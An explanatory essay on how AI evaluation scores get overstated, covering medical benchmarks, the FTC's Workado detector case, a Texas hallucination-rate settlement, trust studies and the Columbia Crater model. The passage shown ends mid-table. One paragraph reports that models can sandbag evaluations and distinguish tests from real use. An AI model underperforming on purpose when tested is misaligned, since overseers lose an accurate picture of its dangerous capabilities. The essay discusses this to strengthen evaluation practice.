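# Overstated confidence in the reported accuracy of AI evaluations

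## What an evaluation score claims

An AI evaluation gives an AI system a set of tasks and scores what it does, to support a claim about what the system can do or how safe it is. Most evaluations of large language models, the text-producing systems behind products such as ChatGPT, produce a single number, usually the share of tasks passed. Developers publish these numbers in a model report, which accompanies a new model and is usually titled a "system card" or "model card".

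Companies and governments rely partly on evaluations when they make highly consequential decisions about releasing models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed. Under the European Union's AI Act, test scores help to show that high-risk systems are accurate enough and to determine which general-purpose models pose systemic risk. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 100 critical studies of such tests and concluded that people place disproportionate trust in them. Even when a score is a correct count of right answers, readers can draw much stronger conclusions from it than it supports.

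### How an evaluation runs

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, breaks an evaluation into parts. A task is a single test with a defined input and a criterion for success. The model attempts the task, and a grader scores its output. The evaluation's score is the average over all tasks. Because a model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, careful testers run each task several times. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which lets people compare systems.

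The grader may be a short program that looks for an exact answer. Such programs are cheap and repeatable, but they can reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. Another language model can grade answers using written criteria. This works better for free text, but the grades need to be checked against human judgement. Human experts are the standard for checking the other two, but they are slow and expensive.

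A multiple-choice medical question is among the simplest evaluations. The model reads a case and four options and picks a letter, and a program compares that letter with the answer key. Testing an agent, a model that takes actions over many steps, requires a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. Anthropic points out that such a test evaluates the scaffold and the model together. Testers also differ in elicitation, the effort they make to get the model's best performance through prompts, tools or extra training.

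Capability evaluations measure what a system can do, such as pass an exam or repair software. Safety evaluations measure how much harm it could do or tends to do. Some test for dangerous capabilities, such as skills useful in a cyberattack, and these work like other capability tests except that a high score is bad. Others test propensity, or how the model tends to behave, such as whether it helps a user who asks for something harmful. A capability result is weak evidence about propensity, and vice versa. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks from AI, notes that showing a system can complete a task is little evidence of when it will attempt the task or how reliably it will succeed.

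### "92 percent on a medical exam"

Suppose a report says that a new model scored 92 percent on a medical exam and describes the test as "reviewed by physicians". Accuracy is how often the model's answers matched the key, which here is 92 percent of the time. Confidence is how sure a reader should be of that figure. A score of 1,171 out of 1,273 deserves far more confidence than a score of 23 out of 25, though both are 92 percent. Credibility is what makes a reader believe the figure, and here it comes from the words "reviewed by physicians".

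Those words may describe useful work, but they leave out what the physicians looked for, what they found, and whether anyone acted on it. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on testing health professionals, make the same complaint about the label "validated". It shows only that somebody collected evidence about a test, and that evidence may have been unfavourable or may concern a different group of test-takers.

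*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026), a study of fourteen language models on medical questions, reports a real score similar to the invented one. Google's MedGemma 27B, a model specialised for medicine, scored 91.99 percent on 1,273 questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination. The reference score for human experts is 87 percent.

A reader who concludes from that number that the model would be useful in a clinic has made four inferences. Laying them out is an idea from educational testing. The psychometrician Michael Kane's framework, as summarised by Cook and Hatala, starts with scoring a performance, then generalises across the material the test covers, extrapolates to real life, and ends with a decision. For an AI model, it helps to treat the test set-up as a separate step because the same model, unlike a medical student, can run with different prompts,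 tools and answer formats.

### From these answers to all similar questions

People buy a medical model to answer questions other than those 1,273. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential questions similar to them. Generalized accuracy is less certain, because a different sample of questions would have produced a somewhat different score. NIST's *New Report*, a web summary of the same work, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

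This uncertainty, called sampling error, arises because a test uses a limited number of tasks and runs. It can push a score up or down, and it shrinks as the test grows. For MedGemma 27B's licensing-exam score, Nananukul and Kejriwal give a 95 percent confidence interval (a range that allows for sampling error) of 90.4 to 93.4 percent. The model's interval on MedBullets, which has only 303 questions, is nearly three times as wide, from 77.8 to 86.4 percent.

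Bias is an error that pushes a score in one direction and does not shrink when the tester adds more tasks. The standard example is contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. Adding more leaked questions makes the score more precise but does not remove the bias. To look for contamination, Nananukul and Kejriwal showed models only the answer options and asked them to reconstruct the question. The strongest models reconstructed about a quarter of the questions. In the ordinary multiple-choice test, the models averaged 88.4 percent on questions they could reconstruct and 81.0 percent on the rest.

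Some of that gap probably arises because some questions are easier both to answer and to guess from their options. The models could not reconstruct most of the questions, and their accuracy on those was close to the overall score, so the paper concludes that familiarity contributes only slightly to the score. The interval of 90.4 to 93.4 does not account for any effect of familiarity.

A confidence interval applies only to other questions from the same source, not to every question a reader might loosely call similar. MedBullets questions imitate the later stages of the licensing exam, but MedGemma 27B scored 82.5 percent on them, well below the bottom of the interval for its licensing-exam score.

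### From this test set-up to others

The licensing exam gives four options for each question. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options and asked the same questions, the average accuracy of twelve models across three question sets fell from 82.3 to 50.9 percent. MedGemma 27B's accuracy fell by 37.6 percentage points. A language model graded the free-text answers, but over-strict grading seems unlikely to explain the fall, because an independent licensed veterinarian reviewed 50 of the grader's verdicts and agreed with 49. Much of the original accuracy evidently came from the options, which let the models eliminate wrong answers or recognise the right one.

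A reported success rate also depends on the rule for counting successes. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75 percent of its attempts at a task. The chance that it succeeds three times out of three is about 42 percent. By the same arithmetic, the chance that it succeeds at least once in three tries is about 98 percent. A model report could list any of these three figures as the agent's success rate.

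A score also depends on elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report on AI models, argues that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation used is a claim about one testing configuration. It cites work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which differences in elicitation produced much larger gaps on certain agent tasks than differences between versions of a model. A score can err in either direction, since printed answer options push it above what the model could do unaided, and a bare prompt with no tools may leave it well below what a more determined user would get.

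### From the test to the ability

People who quote a model's score of 92 percent on medical licensing questions usually mean it as evidence of medical knowledge or clinical reasoning. Whether the test measures any such ability is a question of construct validity. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) surveyed evaluations of medical language models and found that 60 percent of studies used benchmarks built from medical exams, which it argues bear little resemblance to real clinical practice. A pass is good evidence of a medical graduate's ability partly because the graduate has also spent years with patients, and a model with the same mark lacks that experience.

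*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports that ten language models scored much higher on knowledge of clinical guidelines than on clinical cases. Physicians wrote the 1,536 test items in Chinese at three levels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models scored 0.975 to 0.997 on guideline knowledge, 0.292 to 0.658 on standardised patient cases, and 0.182 to 0.447 on scenarios drawn from real laboratory work. In the laboratory scenarios, the models were fairly good at picking out the relevant clinical information (0.770 on average) but poor at matching it to evidence (0.165) or turning it into a recommendation (0.160).

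The levels differ in difficulty as well as in kind, so the drop does not by itself prove that recall and reasoning are separate abilities. But the models' ranking also changed from level to level, which is harder to explain by difficulty alone. The ten models were almost indistinguishable at the top level, and a buyer who chose by guideline knowledge would have learned very little about which one handled patients' results best.

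Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. In its example, arithmetic accuracy supports the claim that a model can serve as a calculator, but not the claim that it is intelligent. By that standard, the 92 percent score supports a claim about multiple-choice licensing questions, and a claim of "expert-level clinical reasoning" would need other evidence.

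### From the ability to use in a clinic

Even a model with the right knowledge has to work with people. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study of 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read scenarios describing a patient at home with symptoms, then named possible conditions and chose a course of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some had help from one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use, mostly internet search.

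When given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases on average. Participants working with the same models named one in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases, and they did worse than the control group. Transcripts show that information was lost in both directions. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out details the model needed. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of conversations, but participants often left it out of their final answer.

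Bean and colleagues also tested the three models on 236 licensing-exam questions about the same conditions and found that the models' scores were largely uncorrelated with how well participants did. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on the questions while the people using it scored below 20 percent on the matching scenario.

The three models date from 2024, and current ones are far stronger. The participants were not ill, and because they were members of the public, the study is only indirect evidence about doctors in a clinic. Exam scores will probably still fail to predict how well newer models work with real users, since a better score doesn't make a patient more likely to mention the right symptom. The study leaves open whether newer models would close the gap with real users.

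### Which way the error runs

When a score is used to choose a product, overstating the model's ability does more harm than understating it. A hospital that takes a score of 92 percent to mean clinical competence buys something less useful than it expected, and possibly unsafe. If the score is too low because the tester put in too little effort, the hospital gets a better product than it expected.

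When an evaluation tests for a dangerous capability, a score that is too low makes the model look safer than it is, and a half-hearted test is enough to produce one. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), on the governance of AI systems that can attack computer networks, therefore treats a developer's capability evaluation as a lower bound on what the model can do, since someone else may get more out of it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' written safety policies, quotes one policy in which the company concedes that others may put significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities than it puts into assessing risk. The paper still gives that policy only half marks on this point, because the company had not shown that its testing matched the effort a potential attacker would make.

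Models can also score below their actual ability. Experiments have produced "sandbagging", in which a model underperforms on an evaluation compared with other settings, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result. This is a reason to trust low scores less, but not evidence that any particular model is sandbagging, a distinction that *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also makes.

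So a reader cannot correct for overstatement by marking every score down a little. Suppose the developer in the example spends a month refining prompts for the medical exam and an afternoon testing whether the model can help someone culture a pathogen. The exam score will probably overstate how well the model performs in ordinary use, and the pathogen score will probably understate what a determined user could achieve with it. Both errors make the model look better than it is, but lowering both scores would reduce the first error and increase the second.

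## A text detector advertised as 98 percent accurate

In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices false advertising, brought a case against Workado, a company that advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. The figure came from a test that students ran on research abstracts, but Workado's customers typically submitted marketing copy and other everyday prose.

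### Where the figure came from

Workado, formerly called Content at Scale, offered its AI Content Detector free from at least November 2022 and later sold unlimited use for $49 a month. The tool coloured each sentence of a customer's text red, orange or green according to how machine-written it seemed. The FTC's *Complaint* quotes the company's website, which advertised "98.3% accuracy" on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard and described the detector as trained on blog posts, Wikipedia and essays.

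Two undergraduates in Norway, not Workado, built the model behind the tool. They trained it for a bachelor's thesis on machine-generated text in academia, then posted it online for anyone to use. The training data was 20,000 research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. It included no blog posts and no text from Claude, Bard or GPT-4. In *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, Sivesind and Winje report that the detector was 98.2 percent accurate on such abstracts. They also published a detector trained on Wikipedia introductions, but Workado didn't use it.

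The students had also tested their academic detector on other kinds of text and posted the results, from which the FTC took two figures. The detector's best accuracy on a mix of human and AI-written non-academic text was 74.5 percent. It caught only 53.2 percent of the AI-written non-academic texts. Workado had not itself tested the detector on the text its customers submitted.

The lower of the FTC's two figures became better known. In an April 2025 press release, the FTC gave 53 percent as the detector's "accuracy rate on general-purpose content", and one of its directors said the product "did no better than a coin toss". But 53.2 percent is the share of AI-written text that the detector caught, and doesn't measure how it handled human writing. A coin toss would also wrongly flag half of all human-written texts. If both of the FTC's figures come from one test with equal numbers of human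 and AI texts, which the complaint doesn't specify, the detector wrongly flagged only about 4 percent of the human ones. The agency was right that the 98 percent claim was unsupported, but its own 53 percent figure was also misleading as a measure of accuracy.

### How one detector gets several scores

The invented counts below are close to the real figures. Each row covers 1,000 texts, 500 by AI and 500 by people.

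| Test | AI texts caught | AI texts missed | Human texts cleared | Human texts flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A, research abstracts | 495 | 5 | 485 | 15 | 98.0% |
| Detector A, marketing copy | 265 | 235 | 480 | 20 | 74.5% |
| Detector B, marketing copy | 480 | 20 | 265 | 235 | 74.5% |

Detector A is the same software in both rows. It learned to recognize abstracts written by ChatGPT, and it misses nearly half of AI-written marketing copy because much of that copy doesn't resemble those abstracts. Both accuracy figures are correct, but only the second is useful to a marketer.

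Detector B has the same accuracy on marketing copy as Detector A but makes the opposite mistakes. It catches almost all the AI-written text and wrongly flags 47 percent of the human writing, which no one could tell from the accuracy figure alone. An editor screening out machine-written submissions might accept that many false flags, but a teacher who used the detector to accuse students of cheating would do serious harm.

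Sivesind and Winje reported that, on academic text, their detector caught 99.7 percent of the ChatGPT abstracts, and that 96.8 percent of the abstracts it flagged were ChatGPT's. These figures imply that it flagged about 3 percent of human abstracts and missed 0.3 percent of the machine-written ones, so nearly all its errors were false alarms. On non-academic text, the main problem was instead that it missed almost half of the AI-written material. A user who knew how the detector failed on abstracts would therefore have had the wrong idea about how it failed on advertisements.

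Accuracy also depends on how much of the text is AI-written. Suppose a customer runs Detector A on 1,000 pieces of marketing copy, of which only 100 come from an AI. At the same error rates, it catches 53 of those and wrongly flags 36 of the 900 human texts. Its accuracy rises from 74.5 to 91.7 percent, although the detector hasn't changed. A detector that never flagged anything would score 90 percent. About 40 percent of the texts Detector A flags are now human-written.

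As with the medical exam scores, a confidence interval would not have exposed the problem. With 3,000 test abstracts, it would have extended only about half a percentage point on either side of 98.2 percent.

### What evidence the order requires

The FTC's *Decision and Order* became final in August 2025. Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and the order imposes no payment. It bars the company from making any claim about how well its detection products work unless the claim is not misleading and the company already has "competent and reliable evidence" for it. Qualified people must have run and assessed the tests behind that evidence objectively, using methods generally accepted in their profession as accurate. The order sets no minimum accuracy, so Workado could sell a detector that is right 60 percent of the time if it advertised that figure and had the required evidence.

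The record-keeping rules are more specific and make a fair checklist for testing any classifier. Workado must keep its test data, with records of where the data came from and how many texts of each class they contained. It must document its choice of metrics and how it kept training data out of the test. It must also keep statistical analyses, including confusion matrices (tables of counts like the one above), and any documents that explain why the test data suit "the expected use cases". The last requirement is central to the case, because nobody could have written a convincing explanation of why research abstracts suit a tool for marketers. Marketing copy lay outside the detector's domain of validation, the engineering term for the range of conditions in which someone had checked it.

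Workado must also keep any test result or customer complaint that casts doubt on its claims, but it doesn't have to publish any of this evidence. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to require independent testing. The Center for AI and Digital Policy also wanted Workado to post its tools' measured performance on its website. The FTC declined because it said the duty to hold evidence already dealt with the conduct alleged in the complaint. Existing subscribers get an email about the settlement, but future customers who see a new accuracy figure will have to trust that the evidence exists. A false claim could cost Workado up to $53,088 per violation.

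### Hallucination rates in hospital summaries

A year earlier, Texas had settled a similar dispute in nearly the opposite way. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' records for the hospital staff treating them. Such software can hallucinate, meaning that it generates false or misleading statements. According to Healthcare Dive, the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001 percent and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000, which are the same limit. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General, Ken Paxton, announced that his investigation had found these metrics "likely inaccurate" and that they may have deceived hospitals. At least four major Texas hospitals were using the software.

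Pieces denied any wrongdoing. It told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately and that the rate was the "sole focus" of the agreement. It also said the state's press release misrepresented the settlement, which, according to Pieces, contained no evidence of any risk to the public. Healthcare Dive asked the attorney general's office how it had investigated but got no reply, and its report on the case includes no competing error rate. The FTC could compare Workado's claim with the students' test results, but outsiders have little basis for deciding who was right in the Texas case.

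The company says its system picks summaries at random, a second AI flags those that may contain a severe hallucination, and a physician reviews and corrects the flagged ones. A rate calculated this way leaves out any errors the second AI overlooks, so if it catches only half of them, the true rate is twice the reported one. A hospital reading "less than one in 100,000" also couldn't tell from the number what made a hallucination severe, or whether the count included errors that physicians had caught and fixed.

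Rates this low are also very hard to demonstrate. Even if reviewers found no severe errors, they would have to check about 300,000 summaries thoroughly to be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000. The company had more than a million summaries by August 2023, but having physicians read 300,000 of them closely would be an enormous job.

When Pieces Technologies (2023) announced its millionth summary, it gave the severe hallucination rate as "less than 0.1%" in one sentence and "<.001" in another, which are the same quantity. The later claim of less than 0.001 percent looks almost identical to "<.001" but is a hundred times smaller. The chief executive described the error rate as "improving rapidly", so the software may have improved that much, but the company may instead have started counting something different, and a reader can't tell which from the two figures.

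The settlement targeted this kind of ambiguity. According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), Pieces must for five years either explain what any advertised metric means and how the company calculated it, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. It must also tell customers about known limitations and potentially harmful uses of its products. The settlement imposed no financial penalty.

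Texas chiefly required a company to show its method to buyers, as EU law will require makers of high-risk systems to declare their accuracy. The FTC required a company to hold good evidence and show it to the regulator on request. Each remedy would fill a gap left by the other. A hospital with its own analysts could learn a lot from a disclosed method, but someone paying $49 a month for a text detector probably couldn't, and is better protected by a rule that the evidence must exist and must fit the product's use.

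### What a stated accuracy does to trust

Both regulators assumed that advertised figures sway people. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) tested this in three experiments with people recruited online in the United States. Participants read about real speed-dating encounters and predicted whether one person would want to see the other again. Then they saw a model's prediction and could change their own.

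In the first experiment, 1,994 people each judged forty encounters. The researchers told some of them that the model had been 60, 70, 90 or 95 percent accurate on earlier data, and told the rest nothing. They had built models for which these figures were true, but chose encounters on which all the models made the same predictions, so any difference in trust had to come from the stated figure. Halfway through, every participant learned that the model had been right on 80 percent of the encounters so far.

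Before that feedback, people who were told the model was 90 or 95 percent accurate followed it noticeably more often than people who were told 60 or 70 percent or given no figure. The stated accuracy explained about 6 percent of the variation in how often participants switched from their own answer to the model's. The effect was modest, but it came from a single sentence, repeated beside each prediction. After the feedback, it shrank to 1.4 percent but didn't disappear. Paying some participants ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

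The other two experiments varied what people saw of the model's performance. In the second, with 757 participants, the stated accuracy was 60 or 90 percent. When the model got everything right, people told 90 percent still followed it more than people told 60 percent, but when it got only 55 percent right, the stated figure no longer had a detectable effect. In the third, with 1,042 participants, the researchers widened the gap to 50 versus 90 percent. The stated figure then still had an effect after people had watched the model get 55 percent right, so an inflated claim can apparently keep some influence despite direct evidence against it.

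Unlike many users of a text detector, those participants were told the model's score. A teacher who runs student essays through a detector seldom finds out which ones an AI wrote, and so can't correct the advertised number. However, the participants were laypeople making guesses with little at stake, and Yin and colleagues warn that doctors making life-or-death decisions might behave differently.

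*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), a study of how people detect deception with a model's help, found that stating any accuracy increased people's trust in the model's predictions, even when the figure was 50 percent. Yin and colleagues saw no such increase from low figures, so the result may depend on the task. If it holds more widely, part of the effect of advertising an accuracy comes from giving a number, whatever its value.

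Readers also seem to neglect whether a model's training data are relevant, which was the problem with Workado's figure. Yin and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Kennedy and others asked people to choose between pairs of models for predicting whether offenders would reoffend. People generally cared most about the size of the training data, who had made the algorithm and its stated accuracy, and less about whether the training data were relevant.

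Working with a system is also an unreliable way to judge its accuracy. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) had people give a system feedback on its output. On tasks with an objectively correct answer, giving feedback lowered both their trust in the system and their estimate of its accuracy, whether or not the system had improved in response. The experiment didn't vary a stated accuracy, so it doesn't directly test the 2019 result, but it suggests that personal experience can make people underestimate a system's accuracy, just as advertising can make them overestimate it.

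### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

A company might leave the uncertainty out of its figures for fear that readers will stop believing them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on this concern with 5,780 people, using mostly official statistics. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. A second group also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third read instead that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

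On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 when no uncertainty was stated, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal statement. The small drop for the range could have been due to chance. When the researchers pooled four experiments, they found that numerical ranges did reduce trust, but only slightly, by about 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for the verbal statement. Ranges had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the figures.

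The fifth experiment ran on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers of an article on the labour market answered questions about it. Some had seen an unemployment rate of 3.9 percent and others "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Readers who saw the range noticed that the figure was less certain, but they trusted it about as much as readers who saw the single number.

This is encouraging for AI developers, although people may react differently to a company's claims about its own product than to official statistics. It also suggests that the usual vague disclaimer, that results may vary, is the worst option, because it reduces trust more than a range does and gives the reader less information. But readers don't take in all the information in a range. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range's width in one experiment, people's sense of how uncertain the number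 was hardly changed. Someone who sees "92 percent (78 to 98)" may understand that the score is uncertain without realising that it is too uncertain to act on. Developers would do well to add a sentence on what the range means for the decision at hand.

### A grade that comes with instructions

Some benchmark designers try to plan for misreading from the start. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops standard tests for AI. The benchmark gives chatbots prompts meant to draw out dangerous, illegal or undesirable answers in 12 hazard categories, and grades each system on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent. An appendix contains a questionnaire on the ways the benchmark could fail and how to mitigate those failures.

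Several design features address possible misreadings of the grade. A buyer might take "Excellent" to mean safe, so the paper states that "no evaluation system can guarantee safety" and restricts the results to particular hazards and uses. Each hazard also has its own grade, because a good overall grade might conceal a weak category. Readers might assume that the grade covers long conversations or other languages, so the authors state that version 1.0 tests single exchanges in US English and can miss hazards that emerge over a longer dialogue. A report explains the benchmark's limits and how the grade was calculated from the responses.

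This is far more than Workado's customers got. The separate hazard grades are especially useful, because a company building a chatbot for teenagers can look up the grade for self-harm instead of relying on an average. The weak point is the one-word grade at the top, because "Excellent" is easier to remember and to print on a website than a paragraph about single exchanges. The Norwegian students had also published their results in full, including how badly their detector did outside academia, but Workado advertised only the best number. Any instructions MLCommons attaches to a grade will protect buyers only if the companies that advertise the grade have to pass them on.

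## The Columbia accident and NASA's rules for reporting simulation results

In January 2003, engineers assessing damage to the space shuttle Columbia used a model on a piece of debris hundreds of times larger than any in the tests it was based on. They said so in a briefing, but the manager who summarised their findings for the people running the mission left that warning out. Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. NASA later wrote a standard requiring such warnings to accompany simulation results given to the people who act on them.

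### What Crater predicted

About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle's external fuel tank and hit the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how engineers at Boeing, a NASA contractor, worked through the following weekend to estimate the damage. They judged from launch film that the foam measured up to 20 by 16 by 6 inches and was travelling at about 510 miles an hour. No camera had a clear view of the impact, so they didn't know exactly where the foam had hit.

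Fragile tiles on the shuttle's underside kept its aluminium frame from overheating during re-entry. To estimate how deep the foam had gone into them, the engineers used Crater, a formula adapted from a 1966 equation for micrometeoroid damage:

p = 0.0195 · (L/d)^0.45 · d · F^0.27 · (V − V₀)^(2/3) ÷ (S^(1/4) · T^(1/6))

Here p is the depth of penetration, L and d are the foam's length and diameter, F is the foam's density, and V is the part of the foam's speed directed straight into the tile. V₀ is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, S is the tile's compressive strength, and T is the tile's density. The constant 0.0195 comes from experiment. For pieces of foam with the same shape, density and V hitting the same tile, the predicted depth is proportional to the diameter.

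Engineers had compared the formula's predictions with real damage in tests using ice in 1978 and foam in 1979 and 1999. The projectiles were no larger than 3 cubic inches, and they hit single tiles, not groups of tiles as installed on the shuttle. Nobody tested larger debris because nobody believed it could hit the shuttle. The team's larger estimate for the Columbia foam was 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times the size of the largest test projectile, and the board's best estimate was 1,200 cubic inches, or 400 times the size.

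The mismatch was less obvious from the formula's inputs, because volume isn't one of them. The board lists approved ranges for four inputs. The foam's proportions, density and speed were within range, but its diameter was 6 inches, and the maximum was 2.

Crater predicted that the foam had penetrated deeper than the tile's thickness, which would have left the airframe at risk of burning through during re-entry. The engineers discounted this prediction partly because Crater had overestimated the depth of damage in the tests with small projectiles, so they regarded it as a conservative tool. They also thought that a denser and much stronger layer at the bottom of each tile, which the formula does not account for, would limit the damage.

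The engineers' argument about the dense layer was physically reasonable, although Crater couldn't show whether the layer would hold. Their argument from the tests was much weaker. The tests showed that Crater overestimated damage from small debris, but the engineers used them to dismiss a result that the tests didn't cover. The board says Crater's precision is unknown outside its validated limits.

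The foam had actually hit the front edge of the wing, which had panels of reinforced carbon-carbon instead of tiles. For this material, the engineers used a similar formula, calibrated in 1984 with small ice projectiles. According to the formula, debris striking at more than 15 degrees would penetrate a panel. In one of the team's 15 impact scenarios, the foam hit a panel at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the engineers judged that it would not penetrate at that angle. Some of them were uncomfortable with this reasoning, but the team did no other analysis of damage to the panels.

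The hole that destroyed Columbia was in one of those panels, so even a perfect prediction of tile damage would not have revealed it. But the engineers made much the same mistake with both formulas. They explained away each formula's alarming result without any test of foam that size.

### How the warning got lost

On the morning of 24 January, the engineers presented their findings to Don McCormack, who managed the mission's engineering support room. They told him that Crater's test data came from far smaller debris. One of their slides was titled "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", but its last line compared the volume of the foam, 1,920 cubic inches, with the 3 cubic inches used in testing.

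The Columbia Accident Investigation Board printed Edward Tufte's analysis of this slide. Tufte, an expert on the presentation of information, pointed out that the "conservatism" in the title referred to the choice of test models, not to the predicted damage. He suggested "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models" as a better title. The slide also used "significant" or "significantly" five times, for effects ranging from a detectable change in a calibration test to the 640-fold difference in size, so readers could not tell from the wording which effect mattered most.

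The engineers' briefing took 40 minutes. McCormack summarized it for the Mission Management Team, which ran the flight, as part of a discussion that took about three minutes, and he didn't show the slides. He said that the engineers had used Crater, "their official evaluation tool", and that there was a lot of uncertainty about the debris's size and about where and at what angle it had hit. He said there could be significant tile damage but that thermal analysis didn't indicate a burn-through. He didn't mention how far the foam was outside the range of Crater's tests. Linda Ham, who chaired the team, asked whether this meant the damage would only require repairs after landing, and he agreed. The official minutes of the meeting don't mention the foam.

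McCormack's reassurance came from a thermal analysis that depended on Crater. The engineers used the damage Crater predicted as an input to models of heat and then of stress. An email from Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the shuttle's heat protection, describes the last case they completed. That case assumed a gouge about 30 inches long that stopped at the tile's dense layer, so its finding of no burn-through depended on the assumption that the layer had held. The managers heard the last model's conclusion but did not hear about the weakness in an earlier model.

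A clearer slide might not have saved the crew. Managers had already turned down the engineers' requests for images of the wing in orbit. The night before the briefing, a flight director had emailed the astronauts that there was "absolutely no concern for entry". The board blames managers for announcing conclusions before they had heard the evidence, and for making engineers prove that the shuttle was in danger instead of requiring proof that it was safe. But the way the engineers' results were summarised made it easier for managers to hold on to what they already believed.

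### Verification, validation and the untested range

NASA began developing a standard for models and simulations in May 2005 because of the Columbia accident, according to Zang, Barth and colleagues in *Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification Theory Meets Aerospace Practice*. The current version, NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (NASA-STD-7009B, 2024), distinguishes two kinds of checking that people often confuse.

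Verification checks whether a model does what its designers specified. A program that calculates the Crater formula without errors would pass, even if the formula described foam badly. Validation measures how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended use. It requires a referent, the real system or data used for comparison. Crater's referent was the damage measured in the ice and foam tests.

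A simulation's domain of validation is the range of inputs for which its results have compared well with the referent. The domain can differ between outputs, so a model may predict the depth of a hole well and its width badly under the same conditions. NASA separately defines a model's limits, beyond which it doesn't work properly. Between the edge of the domain and those limits, a model still produces normal-looking numbers, but nobody knows how accurate they are. Crater's result for the Columbia foam was one of these numbers.

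### What a report must contain

The standard calls for two assessments, each made up of separate factors. The capability assessment covers how people built the model: the quality of its data, verification, validation, technical review and management. The results assessment covers a particular use of the model: how well the use fits the model, the quality of the inputs, the treatment of uncertainty, how sensitive the results are to small changes, and again technical review and management.

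Each factor gets a level from 0 to 4, where 0 means insufficient evidence. For validation, level 1 means the concept behind the model suits the problem. At level 2, the results agree with measurements from a similar system. At level 3, they agree with measurements from the real system in a representative environment, and at level 4, they do so in the actual operating environment, across the whole range of operation. A more detailed model that meets the same conditions can replace the measurements.

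NASA advises against combining the levels into one score. The first full version of the standard, in 2008, did give an overall score, equal to the lowest score among eight factors. *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations*, by Babula, Bertch and colleagues, justifies this choice by saying that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Earlier drafts had used a weighted average, which would have let good management make up for poor validation.

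Three of the 43 numbered requirements deal directly with what went wrong in the Columbia briefings:

- Requirement 26 says that users must either stay within the model's permitted uses and its domains of verification and validation, or attach a warning to the results. The warning, which NASA calls a placard, must give the type of limit exceeded, how far the use exceeded it, and the consequences for the results.
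- Requirement 32 calls for explicit warnings to decision-makers about problems such as broken assumptions, exceeded limits and unresolved defects. Each needs at least a rough estimate of its effect.
- Requirement 33 says that every reported result needs a numerical estimate of uncertainty, a description of it in words, or a clear statement that neither is available.

The option to state that no estimate exists prevents readers from taking a missing estimate as a sign of precision. NASA (2026) has since issued a handbook with an example placard and guidance on AI models, but these methods don't fully transfer to general-purpose AI, because there is no single real system to compare it against.

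The left column below lists the five things a decision-maker must receive. The right column applies them to Crater, using what the engineers knew on 24 January 2003. The rating scale didn't exist then, so the levels are estimates.

| What the decision-maker must receive | What a report on Crater could have said |
|---|---|
| The best estimate of the result | Crater predicts that the foam went deeper than the full thickness of the tile. The engineers think the real damage is shallower. |
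| A statement of uncertainty | No numerical estimate is available. For foam this large, we don't know whether Crater predicts too much damage or too little. |
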